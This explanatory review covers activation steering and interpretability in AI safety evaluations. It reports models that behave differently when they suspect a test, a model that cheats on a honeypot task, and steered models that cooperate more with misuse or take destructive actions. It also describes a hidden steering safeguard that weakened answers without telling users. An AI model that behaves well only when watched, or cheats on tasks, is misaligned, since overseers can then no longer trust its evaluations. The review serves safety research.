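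Researchers therefore use steering to suppress the model's representation of being tested, and check whether misconduct rises. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The researchers recorded activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and on a matched control prompt, and took the difference at every layer. They then steered all the layers at once:

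h′ = h + s n v

Here v is the difference at that layer, scaled to length 1, n is the average length of an activation at the model's middle layer, and s is the strength. Negative values of s suppress awareness. The audit used strengths from 0 to −0.1, which generally left the text coherent. At −0.1, the vector added is only a tenth as long as an average middle-layer activation, but one of this length is added at every layer.

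In 2025, Anthropic tried steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects on honeypots and multi-turn audits. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers used both contrastive pairs and features from sparse autoencoders. Steering made the model mention tests less often and sometimes behave worse. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a blog review, gives misalignment rates of 0 per cent without steering and 8 per cent with the awareness vector subtracted, and calls the second figure more realistic. That conclusion is too strong, since customers don't use the model with its activations altered.

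Steering had modest effects on Opus 4.6. The system card, as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the steered model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, while results on most other evaluations changed little. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or the model may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. In that case, it would do the same with real requests, and steering would have removed a working safeguard.

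### Reading awareness that the model doesn't mention

To interpret these results, researchers need to know whether the model suspected a test in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the average of

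‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If that average is 0.5 and the error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far. The verbalizer still makes things up. Given activations from a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Its claims about general themes were more reliable than its claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

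To measure test awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's answers and had another model grade the description of each. They counted Opus 4.6 as aware if any description referred to an evaluation. In the blackmail scenario, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Opus 4.6's written reasoning in that case never mentioned a test.

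An answer counts as showing awareness if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions, which makes false alarms likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently each time, it would flag about 5 per cent of answers. The researchers checked for false alarms on transcripts of real programming work and found awareness in 2 of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. Measured awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell on the short passage where the model expressed it.

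Measured awareness was also low on real user requests that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts. This is some evidence against the second explanation of the Opus 4.6 results. If the model recognized misuse partly by suspecting a test, that suspicion should also have appeared on real attempts at misuse. But the measure is not calibrated, so a low reading doesn't rule out a role for suspicion.

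Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked the measure by steering. Steering at a strength of +0.1 raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and steering at −0.1 lowered it on all six, including two knowledge tests on which the model never mentioned being tested. They also reanalysed transcripts from the original audit, which had steered the model on nine alignment evaluations. On six of these, the model had shown almost no awareness even without steering, so suppression could have little effect. On the other three, spoken and measured awareness both fell steadily as suppression grew stronger. The commentary on the system card had described a weaker result, in which steering reduced spoken awareness but did not always have much effect on unspoken awareness.

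Part of this agreement may arise because the steering adds a vector for "being tested" to the activations, and a tool that translates those activations might simply detect that vector. To avoid this problem, another check left the activations unchanged. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, turning a chemistry exam question, for example, into a message from someone puzzled by their own laboratory results. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

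### A removed belief or a disturbed model

Even if steering does suppress a model's awareness of being tested, a rise in misconduct could have another cause. A large enough edit can disturb the model's judgement in general, and the model may then comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers can estimate this effect with control vectors, which have the same length as the awareness vector but an unrelated meaning. Suppose misconduct rises from 0 to 8 per cent when they subtract the awareness vector, and from 0 to 6 per cent when they subtract control vectors. The general effect of editing the model would then explain most of the rise.

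gentic.news describes a replication of the Opus 4.6 method by the UK AI Security Institute that included such controls. The team used Anthropic's own contrastive pairs for evaluation and deployment, and compared the resulting vectors with numerous control vectors made from other pairs. These are a more demanding control than random directions, which had far smaller side effects than concept vectors in the measurements of spill-over.

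Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which disturbance is a less likely explanation. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a rule in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the rule, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector at that single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edited text contained no request for odd numbers, so the vector probably changed how the model represented the reward. The method is not reliable, however, and worked about half the time when the researchers tried to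 change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse".

Another approach is to build a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints, labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles, when it was being evaluated but not when it was deployed. Adding a steering vector during an evaluation made it behave as it did in deployment. This shows that the method can work when a model really does behave differently under evaluation, but undoing a harmless habit that researchers trained into a model is easier than predicting what a company's model would do with a chance to cause harm.

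### Newer models and outside checks

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit. This is up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how clearly the tools' readings connect awareness to something the model did. cheema objects that the card says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A steering test addresses that question, which a judge cannot settle by reading a transcript.

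Anthropic has also used steering to investigate the causes of particular failures. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions and for rigour had the opposite effect. The result resembles an earlier finding that a happiness vector stopped LLaMA-2-Chat from refusing.

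Outsiders cannot repeat any of these experiments on Claude because they don't have its weights, but they can change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to a honeypot task stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1. The newer model evidently behaves differently when told about a test, at least on this task, which peralice chose because the same change had been the most informative in earlier work. The added line can only increase the model's suspicion that it is being tested. If the model already suspected a test without the line, it could cheat in more than 34 per cent of runs in real use, and detecting this would require an edit that lowers suspicion.

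Professional evaluators have worked under similar constraints. METR (2026), an organization that assesses AI risks, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model. It could see the model's reasoning, but an ordinary API doesn't let users edit activations. Its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and the company could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Neither group could have discovered a steering result that Anthropic had left out.

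### Steering with single neurons

Outsiders can't check a result on Claude, but they can use open models to check whether a method works in general. The November 2026 study by Shone and Dunlap, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that the output vectors of single neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. The text determines how much of its fixed output vector w a neuron adds, so Shone and Dunlap describe each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. To steer with a neuron, a researcher adds a multiple of w regardless of the context. This requires no contrastive pairs, so it avoids the confounds that pairs can introduce.

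This method requires choosing the right neuron. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that a neuron's output is easier to interpret than the list of texts that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel. Its activation is negative in both cases, so a researcher would have to subtract w to make "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

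*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, and that other small groups handled single steps of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped to find hidden behaviours when auditing fine-tuned models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

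### Steering while customers use the model

Companies have documented much less about steering in their products. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), Anthropic said it hoped its research would eventually let it steer models from the inside and make them reliable enough for businesses. The following year, it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude identified itself as the bridge, as VentureBeat reported in *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version as a demonstration.

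The clearest commercial case is a safeguard against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models, which lasted about two days. Anthropic announced it in the model's system card when it released the model on June 9, 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) quotes the original wording, under which the safeguard would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about, for example, training infrastructure or AI chip design. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included altering the user's query and steering the model, both without telling the user.

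After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The changelog in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the revision on June 11. Requests on some other sensitive topics had gone to Opus 4.8 from the start. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that these safeguards act in under 5 per cent of sessions on average and acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests.

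Such mistakes matter more when the intervention is hidden. Users who don't know that the answer to a harmless request was weakened may conclude that the problem is hard or use a faulty result, whereas after a visible refusal or change of model they could rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Steering suits concealment because it leaves no instruction in the prompt for the model to repeat. The episode is evidence that Anthropic considered steering practical for a paid product, but it provides no public measurement of how well the steering worked.

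The published results on related training methods that use persona vectors and circuit breakers come from experiments on open models, and don't establish whether any company's current products use these methods. Anthropic's recent plans emphasize reading activations more than changing them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey lists monitoring misbehaviour that models don't verbalize as one of the team's main aims, partly because Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.
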